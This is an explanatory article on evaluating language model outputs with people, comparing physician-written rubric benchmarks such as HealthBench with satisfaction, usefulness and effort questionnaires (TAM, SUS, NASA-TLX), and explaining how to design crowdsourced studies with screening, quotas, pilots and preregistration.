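# User-centred evaluation of language model outputs with crowdsourced participants

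## What does user-centred evaluation measure that a rubric score does not?

User-centred evaluation of a language model means asking the people who use its output, or people like them, how well it served them. The output might be a draft letter or an answer to a medical question. Researchers and companies often recruit participants through online platforms such as Prolific, which pay members of the public by the task. They ask participants mainly about satisfaction, perceived usefulness and effort.

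The usual alternative to user-centred evaluation is a rubric score. Professionals list in advance what a good answer should contain, and a grader marks the output against that list. The two methods can rank the same two outputs differently without either being wrong, because they measure different things.

### How a rubric score is made

Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to mark work consistently. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric gives one overall verdict, an analytic rubric scores several qualities separately, and an atomic rubric breaks quality into small yes-or-no statements. OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark (a fixed set of test cases for comparing models), uses atomic rubrics, and later benchmarks in other professions have copied its scoring.

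*ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces one of the conversations, which begins with a person whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. An answer earns 9 points for direct instructions on relieving the strain and improving posture, and 6 for suggesting less texting and more calls. It loses 5 for not advising the person to seek professional help if symptoms such as tingling or weakness get worse.

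*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the score as the points earned divided by the positive points available. If those three criteria were the whole rubric, an answer with good posture advice and nothing else would score (9 − 5) ÷ 15, or 0.27. Adding the warning would raise the score to 9 ÷ 15, or 0.60. Because points earned on one criterion make up for points lost on another, quite different answers can score 0.60.

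An expert rater, a person with professional training in the subject, can decide whether an answer meets each criterion, but this is expensive when there are tens of thousands of criteria. HealthBench instead uses an LLM judge, a language model that grades in place of a person. The judge, GPT-4.1, receives the conversation, the answer and one criterion at a time. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compared the judge's verdicts with physicians' verdicts and reported a macro-F1 of 0.707; the original HealthBench figure was 0.709. Macro-F1 gives "met" and "not met" equal weight and reaches 1 at perfect agreement.

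Experts agree with each other only moderately too. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) built *PRBench*, a similar benchmark for law and finance, and had pairs of experts grade model answers to 101 tasks. The experts agreed with each other at 0.59 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is total agreement. GPT-4.1 agreed with those experts at 0.61. An LLM judge is therefore a fair stand-in for an expert when the task is only to decide whether an answer meets given criteria. These figures don't show whether the criteria are the right ones. Independent experts endorsed 93.9% of them, but that is one set of professionals agreeing with another about what a client needs.

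By late 2026 the original HealthBench no longer separated strong models well, so the InclusionMed Collaboration, which audits medical benchmarks, dropped it and kept its successor, HealthBench Professional (*InclusionMed*, 2026). The successor has 525 cases in which a clinician asks a model a professional question. Like the original, it uses physician-written rubrics, but it also corrects for length because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. The correction subtracts 0.0000294 from the score for every character over 2,000 and adds the same amount for every character under 2,000 (*KMed-31B Technical Report*, 2026).

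The length correction lowers Claude Opus 5 from 67.9 to 57.8 on the 100-point scale and GPT-5.6 Sol from 62.4 to 59.1, which reverses their order. These drops imply average answers of roughly 5,500 and 3,100 characters. The correction is the closest the benchmark comes to measuring a reader's effort, but it penalizes length at the same rate for a doctor between two patients as for a researcher with a free afternoon.

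### Satisfaction, usefulness and effort

Satisfaction is a person's overall verdict on an output or a conversation, given as a rating or as a choice between outputs. Perceived usefulness is how much the person believes the output helps with their task. Effort is the time, attention, prompting, checking and editing the output requires of them. Researchers can ask people about effort or observe it, for instance by timing their edits.

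These all differ from correctness, which depends on how the output compares with the facts or with a professional standard. A reader can be pleased with an explanation that gives the wrong dose. They also differ from the result, meaning what the person goes on to achieve, such as the rash clearing up or the landlord paying. Effort doesn't simply subtract from satisfaction, because people can spend an hour on a draft and be glad they did.

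Rubrics mostly measure correctness and completeness, though HealthBench also has criteria for communication. A rubric score may well predict how satisfied people will be, but we can only check that by asking them.

### Whose task, and whose judgement

A rating also depends on whose task it was. A first-hand rating comes from the person who had the conversation or needed the task done, while an outside rating comes from someone who only reads what a model produced for another person.

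In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) collected first-hand ratings from 23,404 paid Prolific participants in the United Kingdom and the United States. Each participant chose a subject and discussed it with two unnamed models at once for at least three turns, with every message going to both models. Participants then chose the better model, or a tie, on task performance, communication style, fluidity of the interaction, trust and safety, and overall. The researchers work at Prolific, which has a commercial interest in studies of this kind. Participants also picked their subjects because a study was paying them to chat, so they had less at stake in the answers than they would with a problem they already had.

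OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) is an example of outside ratings by experts. One group of physicians wrote answers to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and the internet but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared those answers with the answers of several models, 3,500 responses in all, and rated the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians' answers. One of the qualities the panel judged was helpfulness for health decisions, which is a doctor's estimate of how much an answer would help somebody else.

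A rater's expertise is separate from whether they have a stake in the output. A lawyer who asks a model to summarise her own case file is an expert giving a first-hand rating, while a participant who is paid to read a stranger's transcript is rating from outside. Studies that compare "experts" with "users" often vary training and stake together, so it is impossible to tell which one produced the difference.

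### Two letters about a deposit

In an invented example, a landlord has kept a tenant's £900 deposit, and the tenant asks two models for a letter disputing the deductions. A housing adviser has written a rubric of eight criteria worth one point each. The letter should state the amount, give the tenancy dates, answer each deduction, refer to the check-in inventory, ask for receipts, cite the deposit rules, name the dispute scheme and set a deadline for a reply.

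Letter A meets all eight, but it runs to two pages, and the tenant spends fifteen minutes shortening it and removing phrases that sound like a solicitor. Letter B leaves out the receipts, the rules and the dispute scheme. It fits on half a page, and the tenant sends it unchanged.

| Method | Letter A | Letter B | What the method leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric score | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 | The editing, and whether the tenant would send the letter at all |
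| Satisfaction (tenant, 1 to 7) | 4 | 6 | The three missing points, which the tenant may not know to look for |
| Perceived usefulness (tenant, 1 to 7) | 5 | 5 | Whether the tenant's belief is right |
| Effort | 15 minutes of editing | Reading only | What the editing bought |
| Result | Unknown until the landlord replies | Unknown until the landlord replies | Why the landlord paid or refused |

Adding a ninth criterion to the rubric, for keeping to a page, would still leave letter A well ahead, with 8 of 9 to letter B's 6 of 9. The length correction from HealthBench Professional, whose rate was meant for clinical answers, would not change the order either. If A has 6,000 characters and B has 1,500, A's score drops from 1.00 to 0.88 and B's rises from 0.63 to 0.64.

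More seriously, a grader sees only the letter, which doesn't show the fifteen minutes spent editing it. A tenant who writes slowly might need an hour, while another would send letter A unchanged. A paid outside rater who reads both letters doesn't see the editing either and, with no deposit at stake, may well prefer A for its thoroughness.

The tenant's preference for B doesn't show which letter is better either. At £20 an hour, editing A costs £5. If its three extra points raise the chance of recovering the £900 by a single percentage point, they are worth £9, and A was the better letter for this tenant, though the tenant will never find that out. But if the tenant would never send A because cutting it down is a chore, its eight points are worth nothing. To find out which letter works better, a researcher would have to give many tenants one or the other and compare how many deposits each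 group recovers.

### Where the measures come from

Information-systems researchers were working on these measures decades before chatbots. In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (1989), Davis complained that most subjective measures then in use were unvalidated, and developed scales for the two beliefs in the title. Perceived usefulness meant a person's belief that a system would improve their job performance. Perceived ease of use meant the belief that using it would be "free of effort", as quoted in the online summary *Technology Acceptance Model*.

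The name refers to Davis's theory, which uses the two beliefs to predict whether people will take up a piece of software. In a companion study, *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (1989), usefulness explained more than half of the variation in people's intentions to use a system after fourteen weeks, while ease of use had a small effect that faded. The theory does not predict whether people will do better work with a system, but Petrova and colleagues still rely on it. They treat their task-performance question as a measure of usefulness, and their questions on style and fluidity as measures of ease of use.

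In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues at AT&T took on a problem much like that of the two letters. *PARADISE* considered two spoken systems for train times. Agent A asked callers to confirm each detail and got more details right, while Agent B confirmed them in passing and finished in about half the time. The researchers used callers' satisfaction to decide how much weight to give accuracy relative to call length.

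The method first measures task success with kappa, by comparing the details a call ended with (cities, time of day, train) with the details the caller had been told to get. It then counts costs, such as the number of utterances or the number spent repairing misunderstandings. Each quantity is restated as a distance from its own average in standard deviations, written N below, so that counts and proportions become comparable. A regression on the callers' satisfaction ratings then supplies the weights:

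performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

Here κ is task success, each cᵢ is a cost, and α and the wᵢ are the weights. In the worked example, task success has a weight of 0.40 and repair utterances 0.78. Agent A has higher task success than the other agent (0.83 against 0.66) but lower performance (−0.44 against 0.44). The sixteen callers are hypothetical and the performance difference is not conventionally significant (p < 0.07), so the example illustrates the method but is not evidence about real callers. When *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* applied the method to real dialogues in 1999, task success had a weight of 0.33 and elapsed time 0.14, and speech recognition quality had a larger weight than either.

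PARADISE and HealthBench both compute a score as a weighted sum. Physicians set the weights in HealthBench, while those in PARADISE are derived from users' ratings. Walker and colleagues conceded that their success measure gives a caller who ends up on a slow local train the same credit as one who ends up on the express, a weakness that a rubric could fix.

Public voting on chatbots began in 2023 with Chatbot Arena, a free website that does not measure success and cost separately. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes that the first is better, the second is better, they are tied or both are bad. The site then reveals the models' names. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described the site when it had over 240,000 votes and reported good agreement between the votes and expert raters. The site had more than 3 million votes by the time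 *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) appeared. The votes are first-hand ratings, but they come from volunteers who happened to visit, and each vote combines accuracy, tone, length and everything else into one judgement.

User votes also reflect voters' expectations. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million Arena votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of unchanged models. In the fourteen pairs that voters compared often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters grew harsher over time, and the rise remained after controlling for the language, content and difficulty of the requests. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model in a pair kept winning the same share of the decisive votes. People still preferred the same answers but found more of them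 unacceptable, so satisfaction rates from 2023 and 2024 can't be compared as if voters had applied the same standard.

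## How are satisfaction, usefulness and effort measured?

Researchers usually measure satisfaction, usefulness or effort with an existing questionnaire, and the best-known ones are older than chatbots. Their designers wanted to test office software and aircraft cockpits, so most of the questions are about a whole product or a whole task rather than a single answer from a language model.

### One question about satisfaction

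The shortest measure of satisfaction is a single question, such as "Overall, how satisfied are you with this answer?", with replies from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied). Researchers report the average, or the share of people who chose 4 or 5. The question takes seconds to answer and can be used to rate a single output without rewording.

A question about satisfaction has to make clear what the person is rating, since someone can like a conversation and dislike one reply in it. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, used scores that 90 people gave to individual replies in Chinese-language conversations about recipes, gifts, travel and learning a skill. One score for the whole conversation would not have shown which replies disappointed them.

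Averaging the scores assumes that a 4 means the same thing from everyone, which is doubtful. Wang and colleagues tried several ways of predicting people's scores. Predictions from general-purpose LLM judges had correlations of only 0.13 to 0.21 with the actual scores, where 1 would be perfect. Simply reusing a score from the same person's earlier conversations worked better, with a correlation of 0.33. The best method, which gave the judge a summary of the person's past ratings, reached 0.36.

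### Davis's usefulness scale

Davis's scale for perceived usefulness has six statements. Sauro's *Measuring Usefulness* words two of them as "Using [this product] would improve my job performance" and "I would find [this product] useful in my job". The others are about speed, productivity, effectiveness and making the job easier. Six further statements measure ease of use. In the original version, people answered on a seven-point scale from "extremely likely" to "extremely unlikely".

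Each answer is a forecast because the items use the word "would". *Comparison of Four TAM Item Formats* describes a laboratory study in which Davis had 40 people evaluate two graphics programs. Their predictions of whether they would use the programs at work correlated at 0.85 with perceived usefulness and at 0.59 with ease of use. This is good evidence that the scale measures willingness to adopt software.

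Researchers must reword the scale to measure an experience people have already had. *Comparison of Four TAM Item Formats* (TAM is the technology acceptance model, Davis's theory) replaced ratings of likelihood with ratings of agreement and tested four layouts on 546 IBM employees, who rated the company's IBM Notes software. It puts usefulness on a 0–100 scale by subtracting 1 from the average of the six ratings and multiplying by 100/6, so an average of 5.5 becomes 75. The layouts produced similar scores but different numbers of mistakes. When the strongest agreement was on the left, as in Davis's original, 7.3% of people gave answers that were very inconsistent with their answers to similar questionnaires, compared with 0.4% when it was on the right.

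Rewording doesn't solve the problem that the items are about a job. The tenant who wants a deposit back isn't at work, and nobody can tell from one letter whether a model increases their productivity. The UX-Lite, a shorter questionnaire, fits better. It has one item on ease of use and one on whether a product's features meet the person's needs, as MeasuringU's *Can the UX-Lite Measure Tech Adoption?* explains. The standard wording of the second item is rather stiff ("capabilities meet my requirements"), and MeasuringU's *Does What I Need It to Do* found that the phrase in its title works equally well. "This answer does what I need it to do" is a sensible item for rating one output, though a researcher who uses it that way should test it again.

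### The System Usability Scale

John Brooke wrote the System Usability Scale (SUS) in 1986 at Digital Equipment, a computer maker. Customers tried its office systems in sessions of about half an hour, which left little time for questions. Brooke reports in *SUS* that twenty colleagues rated 50 statements for two pieces of software, one that everybody found easy and one that was almost impossible to use. The team kept ten statements that correlated strongly with one another. Five are favourable, such as "I thought the system was easy to use", and five are unfavourable, such as "I found the system unnecessarily complex". People mark their agreement from 1 to 5.

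Each favourable statement contributes the rating minus 1, and each unfavourable one contributes 5 minus the rating. The researcher adds up the ten contributions and multiplies by 2.5, which gives a score from 0 to 100. Someone who marks 4 for every favourable statement and 2 for every unfavourable one scores 75. Someone who marks 4 for every statement, agreeing that the system is both easy and cumbersome, scores 50. The score is not a percentage, and 50 is poor because the average across many products is about 68. Brooke admits he chose the range because managers at Digital would understand it more easily than one from 10 to 50.

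He alternated favourable and unfavourable statements so that people would read them. He says he might do it differently now, because later research found that alternating them also causes mistakes. Davis had tried the same mixture and dropped it when people's answers grouped by tone instead of subject.

Because the ten statements correlate so strongly, the score measures how usable people found a system but not why. MeasuringU reports that the ease-of-use statement alone accounts for over 90% of the variation in the total score.

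The SUS is poorly suited to evaluating a single model answer. Participants can't sensibly say whether the "various functions" of a paragraph about neck pain are well integrated, or whether they would need a technical person's help to use it. Brooke accepts replacing "system" with "product" or "website", but warns that removing items changes the scale's validity. The SUS makes more sense for a chat product that people have used for a while. But if a study compares two models in the same chat window, many of the statements are about the window, so the scores may hardly change when the model improves.

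### NASA-TLX, with a worked example

The usual questionnaire for effort is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which NASA researchers first applied to aviation. People fill it in about a task they have just done. In NASA's manual, they mark six lines, one each for mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. Each line has 20 equal steps, and software converts each mark to a number from 0 to 100. Five of the lines run from low to high, but performance runs from good to poor, so a performance rating of 30 means the person thinks they did fairly well.

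The person then sees all fifteen possible pairs of the six sources of workload and picks the one in each pair that contributed more. The number of times they pick a source becomes its weight, from 0 to 5. The final score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15. Many researchers skip the pairwise choices and average the six ratings, a version known as Raw TLX.

Suppose a participant has just written a difficult letter with a model's help.

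| Source of workload | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Performance | 30 | 3 | 90 |
| Effort | 65 | 4 | 260 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | 260 | 15 | 830 |

The unweighted mean is 260 ÷ 6 = 43.3, and the weighted score is 830 ÷ 15 = 55.3. Most of the 12-point gap comes from physical demand, which counts for a sixth of the unweighted mean but nothing in the weighted score, because this participant never picked it. The mean of the other five ratings is 51. The remaining 4.3 points arise because mental demand and effort, the two highest ratings, account for nine of the fifteen weighting points.

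With the same six ratings, a participant's score could be anywhere from 28.7 to 58.0, depending on how they weighted the sources of workload. The weights are also crude, because consistent choices always produce the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 in some order, so the top source always counts for a third of the score. Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues (2022), in *Weight watchers*, point out that people have no direct way to say that two sources mattered equally.

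Hart (2006), who helped create the scale, found 29 studies that compared its weighted and raw versions in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*. The raw version was sometimes more sensitive to differences between tasks, sometimes less and sometimes the same, "so it seems you can take your pick". Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, argue for keeping the weights. In their online study, the ratings alone took a median of 81 seconds and the full procedure took 156. The seven people who completed the full procedure had an average score of 65.3 with weights and 51.8 without. That sample is too small to settle whether weighting is worthwhile, but the difference shows that weighted scores from one paper shouldn't be compared with raw scores from another.

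Studies of language models often alter the scale. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) leaves out physical demand and reports the other five subscales separately. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) keeps physical demand but illustrates it with clicking and scrolling. It also includes a useful reminder about the direction of the performance line. If the letter-writer above had taken the right-hand end to mean "good" and marked 70 instead of 30, the weighted score would have risen from 55.3 to 63.3.

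Reporting the lines separately has some merit, since Hart regards them as the way to locate a problem. But she also warns that a shortened or reworded scale must be validated again, and that nobody has established a score at which workload becomes too high. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, reviewed papers on human-computer interaction and found severe problems in how researchers measure mental workload.

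NASA-TLX suits a task such as writing a letter for half an hour, but it is less suited to reading a single answer. Reading one reply may take less time than filling in the form, and most of the ratings will fall near the low end of their scales.

### Observing effort

Researchers can also record what people do. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did both in *The efficiency-gain illusion*. They randomly assigned people to do small tasks, such as naming Olympic medallists, either alone or with a chatbot. A separate group predicted how much time and effort the tasks would take.

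People expected the chatbot to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5 (86.2 seconds with it, 93.7 without), and that difference could be due to chance. On the easier tasks, it made people 10 seconds slower. Prompting took 48.7 seconds of the average task with the chatbot, even though people pasted 41% of the prompts from the instructions.

People reported less effort with the chatbot, averaging 1.74 on a seven-point version of NASA-TLX against 2.36 without it, even though they were barely quicker. A researcher who measured only time would have concluded that the chatbot made almost no difference. In another of the experiments, people chose whether to use the chatbot, and those who worked without it reported slightly less effort (1.99 against 2.11). People may turn to a chatbot because they find a task hard, so it is important that the first comparison assigned them at random.

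Asking people afterwards how much time a model saved them is no substitute for timing them. In a third experiment, participants who had just used the chatbot were more inclined than the others to believe it was the faster way to do easy tasks.

Besides time, researchers can count several other things, and for each of them a low figure has an innocent explanation and a worrying one.

| Measure | What to record | Why a low figure can mislead |
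|---|---|---|
| Turns | Messages the person sends | The person may have given up |
| Time | Seconds spent prompting, waiting, reading and editing | The person may have skimmed |
| Prompts rewritten | Messages that repeat an earlier request in new words | The person may have settled for a poor answer |
| Edits made | Differences between the output and the version the person uses | The person may have missed the mistakes |
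| Facts checked | Searches, links opened, claims compared with a source | The person may have trusted the output too readily |

High figures are just as hard to interpret, because a person may be engaged or struggling. Suppose two people each spend forty minutes and send twenty messages planning a trip with a model. One keeps having new ideas and asks about a museum, then a day at the coast, then somewhere to eat nearby. The other asks for no flights before nine in the morning, gets one at seven, and asks again four times.

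Counting rewritten prompts separately from new requests can help distinguish difficulty from enjoyment, but a novelist who asks for the same paragraph six ways may be enjoying the work. It therefore also helps to ask participants at the end whether they got what they came for and whether they would rather have finished sooner. Participants at home also get interrupted, and a study that counts those minutes as reading time will overstate their effort.

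### Rating one output or choosing between two

Every questionnaire above produces an absolute rating, a number for one output or task on its own. In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two outputs and says which is better. The main advantage is that the person's strictness cancels out. Suppose a strict participant would rate answer A 2 and answer B 3, while a generous one would rate them 4 and 5. Both prefer B. But if the generous participant rates only A and the strict one rates only B, A gets the higher rating, 4 to 3.

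Some people give higher ratings than others. With random assignment and enough people, these differences even out, but they add noise. Researchers can remove some of it by having each person rate several outputs and subtracting that person's average from each rating. Wang and colleagues used a similar correction, shifting their judge's scores to match each user's historical average.

Pairwise comparisons show which of two answers people prefer, but not whether either is good, which is why Chatbot Arena lets visitors vote that both are bad. They also don't show how much better the preferred answer is. If 70% of people prefer one answer, they may all prefer it strongly or only slightly. Nor do the comparisons show why people prefer it, unless the researcher asks about separate qualities, as Petrova and colleagues did in their HUMAINE study.

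Effort is particularly hard to compare in pairs. A tenant can read two letters side by side, but if they write the same letter with each model, the second attempt benefits from the first. Hart notes that doing a very different task just before can also influence people's NASA-TLX answers. Studies of effort therefore work better if they give each person one model, or vary the order of the models and use different tasks of similar difficulty.

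Pairwise questions are usually better than absolute ratings for choosing between two models. A company deciding whether its model is good enough to release needs absolute ratings too. A study can collect both by asking each participant to rate the two outputs before choosing between them.

### Splitting satisfaction into parts

An overall rating doesn't show what the person was satisfied with. The international usability standard that Brooke helped to write separates effectiveness (whether people complete their tasks), efficiency (how much time and effort this takes) and satisfaction. Newer work also divides satisfaction into parts. For example, the CRS-Que questionnaire covers separate qualities of conversational recommender systems, which suggest things like films through dialogue.

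Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, tried to measure the components of satisfaction from transcripts. They had GPT-4.1 estimate customers' effort, their overall satisfaction, and their satisfaction with the handling, the outcome and the product in 8,880 customer-support conversations from a consumer-goods company. All of these scores came from the model, and customers had rated only 537 of the conversations (about 6%) themselves. The study comes from Dimension Labs, which sells the software that produced the scores.

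The instructions to GPT-4.1 separate handling from outcome. Handling covers courtesy, accuracy and follow-through, so an agent who is skilled and kind but can't repair a faulty product still scores well. Outcome covers whether customers got what they wanted, so "a warm agent who left the matter unresolved rates low". Effort includes repeating oneself, chasing a promised call and getting stuck in a loop with a bot.

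GPT-4.1's overall score had a respectable correlation of 0.65 with the ratings customers gave in the chat. Its scores for separate aspects of the conversation, such as outcome and handling, are less convincing. The outcome score correlated at 0.94 with the overall score and at 0.84 with the handling score, and adding the aspect scores to the overall score did not improve predictions of customers' ratings. Conversations that go well may tend to go well in every respect, or the model's scores may be subject to something like the halo effect in people, where an overall impression influences every rating. Hong and Potteiger accept that their design can't fully separate these explanations. They could compare the aspect scores with customers' own answers in fewer than 90 cases. In those, the outcome score correlated at 0.45 with whether customers said the problem was solved, and the effort score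 at only −0.26 with how easy they had found the contact.

The study also reports that customers who never answered a survey were less satisfied than those who did, with average scores of 2.91 and 3.62 out of 5. Both averages are GPT-4.1's estimates, and the one for customers who never answered can't be checked against survey ratings.

The disagreements between GPT-4.1 and the customers are more informative than the averages. Hong and Potteiger read all 83 conversations in which the model's overall score and the customer's differed by two points or more. In 29 of them, the problem remained unsolved and the model gave a low score, but the customer was happy to have been heard or passed to someone who could help. One customer who was missing a large bag of the product gave a 5 after the assistant took down the details, where the model had predicted a 2. In another 23, the model overrated the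 conversation because the assistant was polite. When one customer asked where to buy a particular size, the assistant politely kept offering general guidance, and the model predicted a 4 where the customer gave a 1. A few customer ratings were meaningless, such as the 1 from someone who had called the assistant very helpful and "wanted to press something".

Customers distinguish handling from outcome at least some of the time, and they don't all give the two the same weight. Researchers can ask recruited participants about both directly, with one question about how the model dealt with the request and another about what they got from it. Hong and Potteiger would also measure whether the customer's specific task was finished, which their own scores did not.

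## How is a study with recruited participants designed and run?

Suppose a researcher wants to compare two models on letters disputing a landlord's deductions from a deposit. The researcher has to choose a questionnaire and decide who will answer it, whether participants will read finished letters or write their own with a model's help, and whether each person will try one model or both. Any of these decisions can change which model does better.

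### Choosing and screening participants

The right participants are the people the researcher wants to learn about, in this case tenants with a dispute, but they are hard to find. If one in fifty people on a platform has a current dispute, the researcher must screen about 5,000 people to find 100. Admitting anyone who has ever rented is much cheaper, but most of them will have to imagine having a dispute.

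Tenants are also the wrong people to ask whether a letter cites the correct rules, but platforms offer professionals for such questions. Prolific's *How verified doctors are bringing expert judgment to the heart of healthcare*, for example, advertises more than 20,000 doctors, nurses and other health workers whose credentials the company has checked.

Platforms let researchers filter participants by characteristics such as age, country or job. Prolific also verifies people's identity and screens them before they reach any study, according to its help page *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*. Identity checks don't show whether someone is in a dispute with a landlord, so a researcher who needs such participants has to ask. A direct question ("Is your landlord withholding your deposit?") reveals which answer qualifies people for the paid study. It is safer to list a dozen recent experiences,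 with the dispute near the middle, and have people tick any that apply.

Most studies also need quotas, which limit how many people from each group can take part. Without them, a study fills up with whoever is online when it opens. Researchers can set quotas to match the population, or to make each group large enough to analyse separately.

If researchers recruit large groups whose proportions differ from those in the population, they have to reweight the results afterwards, which is called post-stratification. Suppose they recruit equal numbers of tenants under and over 55, and model A wins 60% of comparisons among the younger tenants and 40% among the older ones. Model A's win rate in the sample is 50%. If three-quarters of all tenants are under 55, its reweighted win rate is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40, or 55%.

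Even a large study may have few participants in some combinations of groups. HUMAINE, the Prolific study with more than 23,000 participants, had only 26 observations from Black supporters of Reform UK. Reweighting also requires population figures. *How Prolific is building the world's most user-centered LLM leaderboard* (Gordon, 2025) describes a study of 514 Americans that excluded people who gave their ethnicity or gender as "Other", because there was too little census information to weight their answers. People who do paid online studies may also be more comfortable with chatbots than people of the same age, ethnicity and politics who don't, and weighting cannot correct for such differences.

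### The pilot

A pilot, or small trial run, can settle questions about the design as well as catch mistakes. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, wanted to know whether crowdworkers rate a film recommendation differently after seeing how the user replied to it. In a pilot with 13 recommendations, they first had the same worker rate each one with and without the reply, then randomly assigned workers to one version. Average ratings of relevance and usefulness were similar. Workers who saw both versions were faster but gave less varied reasons for their ratings, so the researchers chose random assignment.

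Pilots also reveal what participants misunderstand. In internal tests for *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues found that people were confused about how good the texts were supposed to be, so they added a warning that the quality might fall short of expectations.

The pilot study for HUMAINE had 514 American participants. Each person used six models and answered thirty questions about each one, 180 in total. Petrova and colleagues then ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. They had expected to find five qualities, but the estimated correlation between task effectiveness and reasoning was 1.006. A real correlation can't exceed 1, so this was a sign that people's answers didn't separate the two. The main study instead asked about four qualities and an overall winner,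 which saved participants a great deal of time. Effectiveness and reasoning may still be different qualities, because a halo effect would produce the same pattern.

### Fixed outputs or live chat

With fixed outputs, the researcher generates the texts in advance and every participant judges the same ones. This is relatively cheap, and several people can rate each text. But the researcher has to choose the texts, and Popp and colleagues' study shows how much depends on that choice.

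The researchers collected twenty answers from each of four models to a question about a page on their institute's intranet, and kept the best and the worst from each model. GPT-4 had the highest average under all four methods of collecting judgements, but its two answers were both middling, while the other models each had one much better answer and one much worse. A study that used only the best answers would have put Llama 2 or Luminous-Base first, although Luminous-Base was by far the weakest of the four on the benchmark they had used to select the models. Drawing enough answers at random avoids this problem.

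Fixed outputs also leave out the work of writing prompts. In a live chat, participants write their own messages, so the researcher can measure their effort and see how a model recovers from a misunderstanding. But every conversation is different, so some of the difference between models will come from what people happened to ask, and the study needs more participants to average this out.

### Set scenarios or the participant's own topic

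The researcher can reduce that variation by giving everybody the same task. Gordon's participants worked through six scenarios, such as planning a week of meals after being diagnosed with a food intolerance, or emailing an employer who had promised news by last Friday. They were instructed to keep refining the email until they would feel comfortable sending it. Set scenarios make the models easier to compare, but a participant with no food intolerance won't care much whether the meal plan accommodates one.

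Participants who choose their own topic know more about it and may want the answer. But they may choose easy topics, and the researcher loses control over difficulty. For the deposit study, a reasonable compromise is to give every participant the same tenancy agreement, inventory and list of deductions, and let them write their own prompts, though they would still have no money at stake.

### Controlling the length of answers

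People may prefer a long answer because it contains more or because it looks thorough. If the researcher doesn't set a length, the study compares the products as people normally use them. Asking every model for 300 words makes the content easier to compare, but may disadvantage a model that is good at judging how much to say. A third option is to record the length and adjust for it afterwards, as HealthBench Professional does.

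Gordon's study set a minimum of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a maximum of 5,000. The maximum was high to avoid constraining models that reason at length, so it doesn't remove the ordinary differences in length between brief and wordy models.

### How many models each person sees

If each person rates only one model, no earlier model can influence the ratings, but the study needs more participants to even out differences in how strictly people rate. People who rate several models get tired and judge each one against the one before. Randomising the order stops these effects from favouring any particular model, but ratings at the end of a long session can still be careless.

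When a study compares several models on several tasks, the researcher must prevent one model from getting all the easy tasks. Each of Gordon's participants did all six tasks and used all six models, with a different random matching of tasks to models for each person.

Researchers usually hide the models' names so that people don't rate a company's reputation. This makes the test fairer, but in ordinary use people know which product they are using, and that knowledge affects their satisfaction. Siro and colleagues also hid the purpose of their study from the crowdworkers, who might otherwise have paid special attention to the user's reply.

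The rating format affects the cost of a study. Popp and colleagues randomly assigned people to four methods of judging the same eight texts and estimated how many participants each method would need to detect differences between the texts. Their cost estimates are based on pay of €12 an hour.

| Method | Average minutes per person | Estimated participants needed | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
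| Rate each text on a scale | 26 | 13 | €69 |
| Say whether each text meets each criterion | 33 | 160 | €1,044 |
| Pick the best and worst of four texts | 38 | 153 | €1,170 |
| Compare every pair of texts | 61 | 187 | €2,297 |

The estimates are rough, since only five people tried each method, but they seem to conflict with the reason Prolific's *HUMAINE* gives for using pairwise comparisons, which is that they are more reliable than ratings on a scale. Popp and colleagues' participants saw all eight texts, so even when they used a scale, each person's strictness applied to every text. Comparing every pair took 28 comparisons, and three of the five people who did it found it tedious or exhausting. Some resorted to skimming. HUMAINE participants compared only one pair of models per session. Pairwise comparisons make more sense when each person sees two outputs, but a scale makes more sense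 when each person sees many.

### Preregistration

Researchers can preregister a study by publishing a dated plan before they collect data. The plan states the main question, the number of participants, the criteria for excluding participants and the analysis. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Health* page lists one example, a randomised study of models as medical assistants for the public.

User studies need a preregistered plan because they allow so many comparisons. A researcher who measures satisfaction, usefulness, effort and style in five age groups has twenty chances to find a difference. If the models were identical and the twenty tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With a preregistered plan, readers can tell which comparison the researcher meant to make. The researcher can still explore the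 others if the write-up labels them as exploratory.

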